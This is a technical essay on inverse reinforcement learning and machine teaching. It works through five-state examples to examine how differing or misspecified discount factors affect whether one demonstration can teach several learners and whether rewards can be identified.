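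Whether it is worse to teach both learners as if they were patient or as if they were impatient depends on how one measures the loss. If both are taught as patient, the impatient learner loses only 0.0099, while if both are taught as impatient, the patient learner loses 7.2. Melo and Lopes accordingly report average errors of 0.0 and 3.6. But 0.0099 is 98% of what the impatient learner could have earned from state 1, and 7.2 is 44% of what the patient learner could have earned. The 2019 version, by Lopes and Melo, instead reports relative losses of 0.49 for teaching everyone as patient and 0.2 for teaching everyone as impatient, which reverses the ranking. Neither measure is obviously right. A discount factor close to 0 makes a learner's later rewards look small, so adding up absolute losses across a class gives impatient learners very little weight.

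The conflict is even plainer for learners who turn demonstrated actions into inequalities on the reward, as in Brown and Niekum's method. If the learner knows that the teacher takes b in state 2, the pair (1, a) implies

(1 − γ)r(2) + γr(5) ≥ r(3).

The target reward satisfies this at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.01, the left-hand side is 0.02 and the right-hand side is 1, so the impatient learner uses the demonstration to rule out r* itself. The same problem arises with other kinds of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, corrections and emergency stops as constraints on discounted feature totals. These totals depend on the discount factor, so a trajectory that collects its reward late can be better than another at one discount factor and worse at a different one.

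Lopes and Melo first stated the result for learners with different transition probabilities, a similar problem, and then used a short remark to extend it to learners with different discount factors.

### When the optimal policies agree

If r* gives all the learners the same optimal policy, the teacher can fall back on a complete demonstration, which includes an action for every state. Melo and Lopes's Lemma 1 states that two learners given complete demonstrations end up with the same policy only if the demonstrations are the same. For sharing, the useful direction is the converse, that the same complete demonstration gives any two learners the same policy. The 2019 version states both directions. The 2021 article leaves the converse out of its lemma but uses it later.

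The converse follows from the learner's program, in which the constraints from demonstrated pairs do not contain γ. The discount factor appears only in the limits on the reward and in the conversion of values into rewards. That conversion makes v the optimal value function for the learned reward at the learner's own γ. The demonstrated action is therefore strictly the best in every demonstrated state. If the demonstration covers all states, it determines the whole policy, whatever the learner's discount factor.

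If learners with γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9 share the five-state task, the teacher can show (1, a) and (2, b) to both. This is as good as a complete demonstration because the remaining states offer no choice of action.

The 2019 version goes further and claims that class teaching is possible if *and only if* the optimal policies are the same. The 2021 article keeps only one direction, as Corollary 1: if class teaching is possible, the optimal policies are the same. The converse is nearly correct, since the complete demonstration usually works, but it needs two conditions.

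One condition is that the margin ε be small enough for every learner to satisfy all the constraints at once. An impatient learner has less room for this margin because its values lie between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), a range that shrinks as γ falls.

The other is that the target policy must not contain ties between actions with different outcomes. Suppose states x and y each give a reward of 1 forever and state z gives 2. From state s the agent can go to x or y, and from state w it can go to x or z. Under r*, the agent should be indifferent in s and choose z in w. Showing the move from w to z makes the learner value x below y, so it will always go from s to y. Showing an action in s breaks the tie directly, and showing nothing leaves a false tie in w. So no demonstration gives even one learner exactly the right policy. Breaking the tie in s is harmless, because x and y are equally good, but it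 violates Melo and Lopes's condition for success.

### What learners do in states the teacher leaves out

Complete demonstrations are long, so a teacher would normally prefer to leave most states out. When states are left out, two learners with different discount factors can draw different conclusions from the same examples. Melo and Lopes state this as Fact 2 for any non-empty incomplete demonstration in a task with at least five states, but they support it with a single example, in which the learners have γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

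The teacher shows (s₂, a₁) and (s₄, a₁). The table gives the transitions and the values that each learner recovers with Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| State | a₁ leads to | a₂ leads to | Learned value, γ = 0.1 | Learned value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | s₁ | s₃ | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| s₁ | s₂ | s₂ | 0.61 | 9.5 |
| s₂ | s₂ | s₁ | 1.11 | 10 |
| s₃ | s₄ | s₄ | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| s₄ | s₃ | s₄ | 0.56 | 5 |

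The pair (s₂, a₁) means that staying in s₂ is better than moving to s₁, so s₁ must be worth at least ε less than s₂. Since nothing else restrains s₂, it reaches the ceiling, and

v(s₁) = 1/(1 − γ) − ε.

The pair (s₄, a₁) means that moving to s₃ is better than staying in s₄, so s₄ must be worth at least ε less than s₃. But s₃ leads back to s₄, which lowers the value of s₃ as well. With the highest permitted reward in s₃, v(s₃) = 1 + γ(v(s₃) − ε), so

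v(s₃) = 1/(1 − γ) − γε/(1 − γ).

An agent starting in s₁ therefore falls short of the ceiling by ε once, while one starting in s₃ falls short by γε + γ²ε + γ³ε + … in total, because it keeps returning to s₄. These later shortfalls count for more as γ increases, and the two totals are equal at γ = ½. In s₀, which the teacher never showed, the learner with γ = 0.9 therefore takes a₁ towards s₁, while the one with γ = 0.1 takes a₂ towards s₃.

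The published formula for the value of s₀ contains a slip. It should read

v(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) − γε min{1, γ/(1 − γ)},

with "min" where the article prints "max". The learner goes to the more valuable state, which is the one with the smaller shortfall. At γ = 0.9, the printed version would give 5.95 instead of 9.55. The correction does not affect the conclusion that the learners act differently.

This difference is a problem if both learners should take the same action in s₀. With r* = (0, 1, 2, 0, −1), for example, a₁ is best in s₀, s₂ and s₄ for both of them. The two demonstrated pairs teach this policy to the patient learner, but the impatient one still heads for s₃. The teacher has to add (s₀, a₁), which raises the effort from 0.4 to 0.6. With ε = 0.5, even the three pairs fail. They require the values of s₂, s₁, s₃ and s₄ to fall in that order in steps of 0.5, a total drop of 1.5, but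 the impatient learner's values range only from 0 to 1.11. With ε = 0.3, both learners can satisfy the constraints.

### Learners who disagree can sometimes share

Fact 2 also contradicts the proof of Proposition 1, according to which leaving out a state makes both learners indifferent there. The teacher left out s₀, but neither learner is indifferent in it, because each infers a preference from what it learned about other states. Theorem 1 of the 2019 version already constructs a similar case, in which two learners with different transition probabilities take different actions in a state that the demonstration omits. This contradicts the proof of the lemma that follows the theorem.

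If the learners' different conclusions happen to be the right ones, the teacher can exploit them. Neither version of the paper includes the following counterexample, which keeps the transitions and learners of Fact 2 and adds the target reward

r* = (1, 1 − ε, 1, 1, 1 − 1.1ε).

With ε = 0.5 this is (1, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.45). Under r*, both learners should stay in s₂ and move from s₄ to s₃. Their best action in s₀ depends on whether s₁ or s₃ has the higher value. The table compares the true values, which each learner would compute if given r*, with the values it recovers from {(s₂, a₁), (s₄, a₁)}.

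| γ | True v(s₁) | True v(s₃) | Best action in s₀ | Learned v(s₁) | Learned v(s₃) | Learner's action in s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 1.06 | a₂ | 0.61 | 1.06 | a₂ |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 7.39 | a₁ | 9.5 | 5.5 | a₁ |

The optimal policies differ in s₀, but one demonstration of two pairs gives each learner its own optimal policy. Corollary 1 is stated without the qualifier "in general", so this counterexample shows that it is false for the learners Melo and Lopes define. Proposition 1 includes the qualifier and can be true only if "in general" means "not always".

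Choosing 1.1 simplifies the calculation because r* is then exactly the reward that the impatient learner recovers, but the example does not depend on this choice. With the other rewards unchanged, both learners learn the right policy for any reward in s₄ between about −3.9 and 0.89.

Success depends on which learners are in the class. Under r*, the best action in s₀ switches from a₂ to a₁ at γ ≈ 0.59, but learners taught by this demonstration switch at γ = ½. A third learner with γ = 0.55 would therefore take a₁ when it should take a₂. The demonstration contains no information about the true switching point, and it works for the original two learners only because 0.1 is below both switching points and 0.9 is above both.

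The part of the proof about included states still holds. If two learners have different, strictly best actions in a state, a shared demonstration cannot include that state. The learners therefore cannot share a demonstration if at least one of them needs an example from a state where they disagree to learn its policy. In the five-state example, at least one learner needs an example from state 1, because no other choice compares state 2 with state 3. In the counterexample, the teacher can leave out s₀ because the examples in s₂ and s₄ already determine how s₁ compares with s₃.

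Even if each learner can be taught without demonstrations in the states where their optimal actions differ, a demonstration that suits one learner might not suit another, so the teacher has to find a set of pairs from the remaining states that works for all of them. Adding correct pairs does not always help. For example, a learner with γ = 0.1 who sees only (s₄, a₁) takes a₁ in s₀, but takes a₂ there if it also sees (s₂, a₁). Since the teacher has an exact model of each learner, it can test a candidate demonstration by solving every learner's program. A teacher who only checks whether the learners' optimal policies are equal will sometimes prepare separate demonstrations when one would suffice.

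The exception also depends on whether the learner's program limits rewards or only values. The 2021 program limits the reward in each state to Rmax, while the 2019 version limits only the values, to Rmax/(1 − γ). If each value in the 2019 version is written as this limit minus a shortfall, the limit cancels from every inequality imposed by the demonstration. The learner then looks for the smallest total shortfall subject to constraints that do not contain γ. As long as there is enough room below the limit and the program has a single solution, learners who differ only in γ will find the same shortfalls and follow the same policy after any demonstration.

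So the 2019 learners cannot share a demonstration if their target policies differ, though not because the learners are indifferent in omitted states. Given (s₂, a₁) and (s₄, a₁), both would take a₂ in s₀. They would also assign s₃ a reward of 1 + γε, which the 2021 program forbids because it exceeds Rmax. The learners of Fact 2 generalise differently because of this limit.

### Three aims of teaching

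Whether a class can share a demonstration also depends on what the teacher wants the learners to do. So far, the teacher has wanted each learner to act optimally for r* under its own discount factor γ. This goal suits learners whose γ reflects a preference or a chance of survival.

A teacher may instead want every learner to copy one policy. According to *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019), work on IRL typically assumes that the learner aims to match the behaviour it sees. The paper studies learners who also have their own preferences, which may represent biases, physical constraints or a different view of the world. It finds that a teacher can do significantly better by accounting for those preferences than by ignoring them.

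Copying a patient teacher makes sense if the learner's smaller discount factor is only a planning shortcut. In state 1, a learner that plans with γ = 0.4 but whose true discount factor is 0.9 does better by copying the teacher than by planning with r*, even though copying counts as a failure under the class-teaching condition.

Learners with different discount factors can share a complete demonstration if the aim is for them to copy the policy and they can represent enough different rewards. If a policy is strictly optimal for some reward at one discount factor, there are state values v under which each of its actions leads to a strictly higher expected value at the next state than the alternatives do. A learner with any other γ can keep the same v and compute a different reward from it. The learner may have to rescale the values and add a constant to keep the rewards between 0 and Rmax,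 but this does not change the policy, and a small enough ε will fit.

In the first row of the five-state table, for example, after seeing (1, a) and (2, b), the patient learner infers the reward (1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 1) and the impatient one infers (1, 1, 0.01, 0.01, 1). The impatient learner needs a much bigger reward gap between the good and bad states to justify the same behaviour.

A learner with a narrower choice of rewards may be unable to copy the demonstration. Suppose the impatient learner's only possible rewards are multiples of (0, 0, 1, 0, 2). A positive multiple makes it take b in both states 1 and 2, a negative multiple makes it take a in both, and zero leaves it indifferent, so no multiple makes it prefer a in state 1 and b in state 2. Some policies cannot be strictly optimal for any learner. If two states offer the same choice between x and y, no reward that depends only on the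 state can make x strictly better in one and y strictly better in the other.

The most demanding aim is for each learner to learn r* itself. Neither of the rewards just mentioned is close to r*, and the difference would matter if a learner's discount factor changed after the lesson. A learner with the reward (1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 1) would still take a in state 1 at γ = 0.01, where b is optimal under r*. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves related results for agents that do not discount exponentially. For any reward such an agent might have, another reward explains its behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. A learned reward that correctly reproduces an agent's behaviour may therefore fail under another way of discounting.

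A difference in discount factors can even help a learner identify the reward, if the demonstrators differ and the learner knows their discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) summarises earlier results for agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. Under certain conditions on the transitions, a learner can identify a shared reward up to a constant from the optimal policies at two known discount factors. In a numerical experiment in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), a learner fitted a reward to policies that were optimal at γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.25. Its errors were about a tenth as large as when it used only one of the policies.

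The five-state example has no such bonus, but two policies still narrow down the reward. A teacher could label each example in state 1 with the discount factor for which it is correct: a at 0.9 and b at 0.01. Together with (2, b), these labelled examples imply

0.1r(2) + 0.9r(5) > r(3) > 0.99r(2) + 0.01r(5).

Any reward function that satisfies these inequalities and is higher in state 5 than in state 4 produces the right action for both learners. So (1, a) and (1, b) no longer conflict once the learners know which learner each action is for. Melo and Lopes's demonstrations do not include these labels, and their learners interpret every pair as advice for themselves. Even with labels, a learner with γ = 0.4 would have to compare 0.6r(2) + 0.4r(5) with r(3), and the inequalities do not determine which is larger.

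### Why supervised learners are easier to teach together

Melo and Lopes cite results from supervised learning, where the teacher shows inputs with their correct outputs. In those results, a whole class can share examples only if the learners are allowed to end up slightly wrong. Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017) show in *No Learner Left Behind* that teaching every learner exactly with shared examples is generally impossible.

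One of their examples uses ridge regression, a way of fitting a line that shrinks the estimated slope towards zero by an amount that depends on a penalty λ. In one dimension, the estimate is

Σxy/(λ + Σx²).

If two pupils with different penalties see the same data, their slope estimates have the same numerator but different denominators, so no finite set of examples can give both the same non-zero slope. As Σx² grows, the penalties matter less and the estimates approach each other. If the penalties are 1 and 2, the true slope is 1 and no input may exceed 1 in absolute value, four examples can bring both estimates within 0.1 of the true slope.

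Zhu and colleagues also consider pupils who estimate the mean of a normal distribution and start from different guesses. Suppose each pupil gives its initial guess the same weight as one example. After n examples, two pupils whose guesses were 10 apart will have estimates 10/(n + 1) apart, whatever numbers the teacher shows. The teacher can choose examples that centre these estimates on the true mean, so that each is off by 5/(n + 1), and 49 examples are then enough to bring both within 0.1. The same examples work for any number of pupils whose guesses lie between those two, because the number required depends on the spread of the initial guesses and not on the number of pupils.

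Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, study pupils who adjust their estimates a little after each example. The pupils start from different estimates and learn at different rates, and the teacher knows both. In each round the teacher finds the direction in which the pupils' errors are largest overall, with some weighting for their learning rates, and presents an example in that direction. Each pupil's error in that direction shrinks or stays the same, provided the example is not too large for the fastest learner. Errors in other directions do not change. The number of rounds needed to bring every pupil within ε of the target grows in proportion to log(1/ε) and to the number of pupils or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller. For a large class, this is far fewer rounds than teaching each pupil separately would take.

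In Yeo and colleagues' setting, a suitable example never moves a learner away from the target, because the correct output for a given input is the same for everyone. In IRL, the correct action in state 1 depends on the learner. The pair (1, a) helps the learner with γ = 0.9 but misleads the one with γ = 0.01, and repeating it or adding other pairs does not correct this. Allowing small errors does not solve the problem either, because a finite task has only finitely many possible demonstrations. If none of them teaches the whole class exactly, the teacher cannot reduce the error below some positive minimum.

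A teacher in this position can still choose the least bad demonstration. For a mixed class, *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes minimising either the worst-off pupil's error or the average error over all pupils. In the five-state example, teaching everyone as patient is better by both criteria if the teacher counts absolute losses, and teaching everyone as impatient is better if the teacher counts relative losses.

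Even where a common lesson exists, it can be much longer than a tailored one. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) considers pupils who must learn the same concept from the same starting knowledge but need different prerequisites to reach it. For any number of pupil types, it constructs a case in which a tailored lesson of a given length is enough for each type, but a common lesson must grow in proportion to the number of types. The common lesson has to cover each type's prerequisites separately, and time spent on one type doesn't help the others.

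## Inferring the reward when the discount factor is wrong or unknown

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can often still reproduce the demonstrated behaviour, because it can adjust the reward until the behaviour looks optimal. The adjusted reward works in the demonstration's environment but may fail in others.

Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 takes a in state 1 of the five-state example and b in state 2. As before, a learner that knows about the choice in state 2 infers from (1, a) that

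(1 − γ)r(2) + γr(5) ≥ r(3),

where γ is now the learner's own discount factor. If the learner already knows that r(3) = 1 and r(5) = 2, only r(2) is left to adjust, and the inequality becomes

r(2) ≥ (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ).

A demonstrator who takes b in state 1 gives the same inequality with the sign reversed. The true value of r(2) is 0.

| Learner's γ | r(2) after seeing a in state 1 | r(2) after seeing b in state 1 |
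|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 0.99 | at most 0.99 |
| 0.4 | at least 0.33 | at most 0.33 |
| 0.5 | at least 0 | at most 0 |
| 0.9 | at least −8 | at most −8 |
| 0.99 | at least −98 | at most −98 |

When a learner with γ = 0.01 sees the demonstrator pass up a reward of 1, it infers that state 2 itself must be worth about 0.99, because it gives almost no weight to what comes after. A learner with γ = 0.9 that sees an impatient demonstrator take b makes the opposite mistake. It gives later rewards a lot of weight, so it infers that state 2 must have a reward of −8 or less for the demonstrator to turn down state 5. In this example, assuming too little patience never raises the inferred r(2) above 1, but assuming too much can lower it without limit as γ approaches 1.

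Neither error shows in the original environment, where each learner acts as its demonstrator did. If a new environment offers a choice between staying in state 2 forever and staying somewhere with a reward of 0.5, the learner that believes r(2) = 0.99 stays in state 2 and receives no reward. The learner that believes r(2) = −8 will take a long detour to avoid state 2, which is harmless. If it can reach state 5 in two steps through state 2 or in seven steps by another path, it values the short route at 9 and the long one at 9.6, so it takes the long one, although the short route is worth 16.2 under r*.

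### Mistaking future value for present reward

The learner can also adjust every state's reward at once. The previous section noted that a learner can keep the state values v and compute a new reward from them at its own γ. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ*, the new reward is

r′(s) = r*(s) + (γ* − γ) max p(s, b)v.

The added term is a share of the value the demonstrator expects from the next state. A learner that assumes too low a γ therefore counts some future reward as present reward. In an appendix to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues use the same construction for agents that collect rewards on arrival, where the added term is (γ* − γ)V.

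In the five-state example, with γ* = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, this gives r′ = (16.02, 17.8, 9.9, 0, 19.8). These rewards are close to the demonstrator's values, (16.2, 18, 10, 0, 20), and become identical to them as γ falls to 0. Under this construction, a learner that assumes a completely impatient demonstrator will recover the value function and mistake it for the reward.

Values depend on where actions lead, so they do not carry over when the environment changes. Suppose b in state 2 now leads to state 4 instead of state 5. Going to state 2 is now pointless, and at any positive γ an agent with r* would take b in state 1. The learner with r′ and γ = 0.01 still credits state 2 with the value of reaching state 5. It values state 2 at 17.8 and state 3 at 10, so it still takes a and earns nothing.

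### Shaping rewards and the discount factor

A learner cannot avoid this problem by fitting the behaviour more closely, because adding the potential-based reward γh(s′) − h(s) from the first section to each move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is the only form of extra reward guaranteed to do so when the transitions and the original reward are unknown.

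The γ in the formula has to be the agent's own. If someone builds the extras for a discount factor γ′ and gives them to an agent with discount factor γ, they no longer cancel. Entering s′ brings γ′h(s′), and leaving it one step later costs h(s′), which the agent discounts to γh(s′). The agent is left with

(γ′ − γ)h(s′)

for every state that it enters.

If the extra rewards are built for γ′ = 0.9, with a potential of 1 on state 2 and 0 elsewhere, an agent that takes a in state 1 receives 0.9 on entering state 2 and loses 1 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later and is discounted by γ, so the value of a changes by 0.9 − γ. For an agent with γ = 0.9, this change is zero and its behavior stays the same. For an agent with γ = 0.4, the value of a rises from 0.53 to 1.03 while b stays at 0.67, so the agent switches from b to a, and the original and modified rewards are not policy-equivalent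 at this discount factor.

Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They call the rule by which an agent turns a reward into behaviour a behavioural model. A learner assumes one model, but the demonstrator may follow another. The learner's assumption is robust if every reward the learner could infer has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The theorem concerns two models that differ only in their discount factors, where the behaviour under each model stays the same when potential-based shaping with that model's γ is added to the reward. Assuming one of them when the other is correct is never robust, unless the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next.

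To see why, suppose that in the five-state example the demonstrator has γ = 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.4. The demonstrator behaves identically under r* and under r* with the extras above, so the learner must draw the same conclusion in both cases. But these two rewards have different optimal policies at γ = 0.4, so that conclusion is wrong for at least one of them. Judging the result at γ = 0.9 does not help, because the learner cannot distinguish any reward it infers from the same reward with extras built for 0.4, and the two can have different optimal policies at 0.9.

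The theorem covers optimal agents and maximum-entropy agents, since both ignore these extras. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a learner that has the wrong transition probabilities. They add that the theorem requires *exactly* the same optimal policies, and that the policies will presumably be similar if the two discount factors are close. That holds only if the size of the potentials is limited. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the leftover is only 0.01h, but a potential of −1,000 on state 2 still changes it by 10, which is enough to reverse the choice in state 1. A learner that picks rewards of modest size from those that fit the demonstrations will probably avoid such cases, but the demonstrations alone do not rule them out.

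Their rewards can depend on the action and the next state as well as the current state. Melo and Lopes's learners assign rewards to states alone, and most potential-based shaping terms can't be written that way. This restriction removes some of the ambiguity, but a wrong γ can still do harm, since the rewards of 0.99 and −8 for state 2 both depend only on the state.

### Two known discount factors

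If the learner knows the demonstrators' discount factors and they differ, the dependence on γ becomes useful. The previous section mentioned that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch could identify a reward up to a constant from the optimal policies at two known discount factors. Their agents receive a bonus for randomness, so they take every action with some probability, and the probabilities reveal how strongly they prefer one action to another. If λ is the size of the bonus, then in state 1

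λ log(π(a)/π(b)) = γ(v(2) − v(3)).

This is an equation, whereas a demonstrated action alone gives only an inequality. The equation still does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues show that, for any choice of values, some reward produces the observed policy with those values. Observing a second policy under a different discount factor removes this freedom, since the same reward must produce both policies.

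Apply this to the five-state example, with λ known and r(4) set to 0 because the overall constant is arbitrary. Once the learner has allowed for the bonus, the choice probabilities in state 2 give r(5) = 2. Those in state 1 give the exact value of (1 − γ)r(2) + γr(5) − r(3), which under r* is 2γ − 1. So the two demonstrators yield

- r(3) = 1 + 0.1r(2), from the one with γ = 0.9;
- r(3) = 1 + 0.99r(2), from the one with γ = 0.01.

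Each equation alone has infinitely many solutions, but together they have only one, r(2) = 0 and r(3) = 1, which are the true rewards. No action leads to state 1, so its reward cannot affect any choice and remains unknown. Cao and colleagues place conditions on the transitions that rule out such gaps.

### Why economists need an extra assumption to find γ

Economists estimate similar models from people's choices, with unobserved changes in taste in place of the bonus for randomness. They often observe a population that they assume shares one discount factor, which they want to estimate. If the reward may depend freely on the state and action, they cannot do this from choices alone, because for any γ there is a reward that fits the choices equally well.

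Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that an exclusion restriction can make it possible to infer the discount factor γ. The restriction assumes that some circumstance affects a person's future prospects but not their immediate payoffs. If people in two such situations have the same immediate payoffs but choose differently, the difference must come from their prospects, and its size shows how much weight they give the future. Magnac and Thesmar applied the restriction to a quantity that mixes present payoffs with future values, which makes it difficult to judge whether the assumption is plausible. Abbring and Daljord (2020) applied it to the payoffs alone, which is easier to defend, but the resulting equation for γ can have more than one solution.

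The five-state example has this difficulty even when the observer knows every reward. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, an agent in state 1 prefers b to a by

(γ − 2γ²)/(1 − γ).

This difference is about 0.01 at γ = 0.01, where neither option is worth much to the agent, and also at γ = 0.495, where both are worth nearly 1. An observer who sees only the choice in state 1 therefore cannot distinguish a very impatient agent from one whose discount factor is just below the switching point of ½. The choice in state 2 distinguishes them, because the preference for b there is 0.02 at γ = 0.01 and 1.96 at γ = 0.495.

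### Several demonstrators with unknown discount factors

Suppose the demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors, and the learner knows neither the reward nor the discount factors. In the five-state example, each demonstrator provides two equations, one from state 1 and one from state 2. The unknowns are r(2), r(3), r(5) and one γ per demonstrator. Two demonstrators give four equations for five unknowns, so at least one unknown stays undetermined. Three demonstrators give six equations for six unknowns, so three is the smallest number that could be enough to determine them all.

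Yao and colleagues study this problem in general. One of their motivating examples is intensive care units, which differ in how aggressively they take patients off ventilators. They interpret a more aggressive practice as a smaller discount factor applied to the same goal. They develop two algorithms, one for demonstrators who always take the best action and one for those who also value randomness.

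For optimal demonstrators, the obvious approach is to extend Ng and Russell's method. It looks for the reward that maximizes the margin by which the demonstrated action is better than the next-best one, summed over all states. With several demonstrators, the learner would also sum over demonstrators and search over the discount factors as well as the reward.

Yao and colleagues show that this can fail in a toy task with three actions in the starting state. One leads directly to the end with probability 0.95, and the agent gets 10 on arrival. Another leads to an intermediate state worth 6 with probability 0.9, and the third leads to one worth 7 with probability 0.6. If an action fails, the agent stays where it is. Both intermediate states lead to the end. The direct action is best for γ below 0.43, the action leading to 6 is best between 0.43 and 0.88, and the action leading to 7 is best above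 0.88.

Given a demonstrator of each type, the naive method assigns them discount factors of 0, 1 and 1 and puts all the reward on the end state. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the reward's value and every route eventually reaches the end, so all three actions are equally good. The method therefore explains two of the demonstrators by treating them as indifferent, and its margin comes entirely from the one with γ = 0. In new versions of the task, the inferred reward lost 21% of the achievable value on average.

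Their remedy takes two steps for each proposed set of discount factors. A linear program first finds the comparisons in which each demonstrator's action can be strictly better than an alternative, and rejects the proposal if these comparisons fail to distinguish any two demonstrators. A second program then chooses the reward that makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible, so the learner can no longer compensate for a tie with a large margin elsewhere. An outer search proposes the discount factors using Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial based on the results so far. In the toy task, it found the best solution within 100 trials, while a grid with steps of 0.01 would have needed about a million.

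For demonstrators who value randomness, the algorithm looks for a reward and a set of discount factors that reproduce the demonstrators' average feature totals. If the policies are exact but the discount factors are wrong, there may be no such reward, or exactly one that is not the true reward. Yao and colleagues tested a grid of discount factors in three tasks. With three demonstrators, a reward could fit only under the true discount factors. With two demonstrators in the toy task, every pair of different discount factors had a reward that fitted perfectly, so a perfect fit was no evidence that the learner had the right discount factors. About 40% of these rewards lost more than half of the achievable value in new environments.

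The table gives the discount factors the second algorithm learned and the average share of value lost when using each algorithm's reward in 100 randomly altered environments. In the second task, the agent chooses between a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and in the third, it risks falling off a cliff.

| Task | True γ | Learned γ, second algorithm | Value lost, first algorithm | Value lost, second algorithm |
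|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 0.9% | 21% |
| Small or large reward | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm ranked the demonstrators correctly by patience in every task but usually overestimated their discount factors. Only the true discount factors fit exactly, but the algorithm accepts feature totals that match within a tolerance, which Yao and colleagues explain allows other solutions. A learner with a limited number of demonstrations has the same difficulty because it never has the exact policies. Most of the learned rewards still transferred well. The exception is the second algorithm's reward in the toy task, which did no better than the naive method's.

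A learner can benefit from varied demonstrators, because the reward it infers has to explain every demonstrator's policy, and each policy rules out more candidate rewards. Teaching gets harder when the learners vary, however, because the teacher has to find one demonstration that works for all of them, and each new learner can rule out demonstrations that suited the others.

### Using a discount factor that is too small on purpose

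Even a learner that knows the demonstrator's discount factor might do better with a smaller one. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) tested this on four kinds of grid task. In two, the agent heads for one of several equally good goals, with 4 goals on a 100-cell grid or 6 on a 225-cell grid. In the other two, the reward depends on the colours of ten objects scattered over 100 cells. The demonstrator's discount factor was always 0.99.

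The learner received a limited number of state-action pairs and tried 20 discount factors between 0 and 0.99. For each, it inferred a reward from 80% of the pairs, then counted how often the resulting policy's action differed from the demonstrator's in the other 20%. It kept the discount factor with the fewest differences. Xu and colleagues repeated this in ten random environments per task, using both a version of Ng and Russell's method and a maximum-entropy method that looks a fixed number of steps ahead instead of discounting.

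The best discount factor γ was below 0.99 in all four tasks, whatever the amount of data. With little data, the number of states with wrong actions fell and then rose sharply as γ increased. The best γ was high with very few demonstrations, lower with a moderate number and higher again with many. Choosing γ by this kind of cross-validation came close to choosing it with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy.

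The proposed explanation is overfitting, as in Jiang and colleagues' work on planning with an inaccurate model. Xu and colleagues bound the loss from using a smaller discount factor γ̂ instead of the true γ₀ by the sum of two terms. The first is the earlier bound on the loss from planning with too small a discount factor, Rmax/(1 − γ₀) − Rmax/(1 − γ̂), which shrinks as γ̂ rises towards γ₀. The second is the error from inferring the reward from few examples. It grows with γ̂, partly because it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ̂)² and partly because, they argue, a larger discount factor makes more policies optimal for some reward, which gives the learner more ways to overfit.

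The argument about the number of policies does not hold for discount factors above 0. The count includes every policy that is optimal for at least one reward function under which each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. Take a policy that is optimal for such a reward function at γ = 0.9, and let V(s) be its values. Adding 8V(s) to the reward of every action in each state s makes the same policy optimal at γ = 0.1, and does not change which action has the highest immediate reward. The same construction, with a different multiple of V(s), works for any two positive discount factors, so the number of policies is the same for all of them.

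Another problem is that in the theorem, the inference error falls as 1/√N for N demonstrated pairs, but the derivation in the appendix gives a threshold that grows as √N. Even if the bound is correct, it is too loose to predict the experimental results. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the horizon term alone is 90Rmax, and no policy can lose more than 100Rmax.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theory, though some of their details may favour short horizons. In the two tasks with equally good goals, the demonstrator heads for the nearest one. This behaviour barely depends on γ (see the section on switching points), so a small discount factor does little harm there. The version of Ng and Russell's method treats every state without a demonstration as if the task ended there, and this mistake affects a learner more when it looks further ahead. In the maximum-entropy experiments,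 the total number of demonstrated states was fixed, so a shorter horizon meant more separate trajectories, each from a random starting point. Part of the improvement may come from better coverage of the grid.

The measure of success matters too. Xu and colleagues counted matching actions in the environment of the demonstrations, and their learner used the inferred reward with the same γ it had used to infer it. This measures how well the learner copies the demonstrator's policy, which is one of the three aims of teaching. A reward inferred with too small a γ can let the learner copy the policy well and still be a poor guide in a new environment, as the value of 17.8 for state 2 showed.

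### Demonstrators whose plans change over time

So far every demonstrator has discounted future rewards by a constant factor per step. As two rewards come closer, both gain value by the same factor, so the demonstrator never changes its mind about which is better. With hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, this preference can change. The simplest form of hyperbolic discounting divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, so value falls steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that.

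Suppose someone values a doughnut at 6 and a café meal at 12. One doughnut shop is three steps away. In the other direction, an identical shop is four steps away and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, the café is worth 12/7 ≈ 1.71 and the nearer doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets off for the café. When they reach the second shop, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 12/3 = 4, so they stop and buy the doughnut.

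A learner that assumes a constant discount factor cannot explain this behaviour with any positive reward for doughnuts. Stopping at the second shop implies that the person prefers a doughnut now to the café two steps later. But someone with that preference and a constant γ would have gone to the nearer shop. That leaves only strange explanations, such as the two shops selling different doughnuts.

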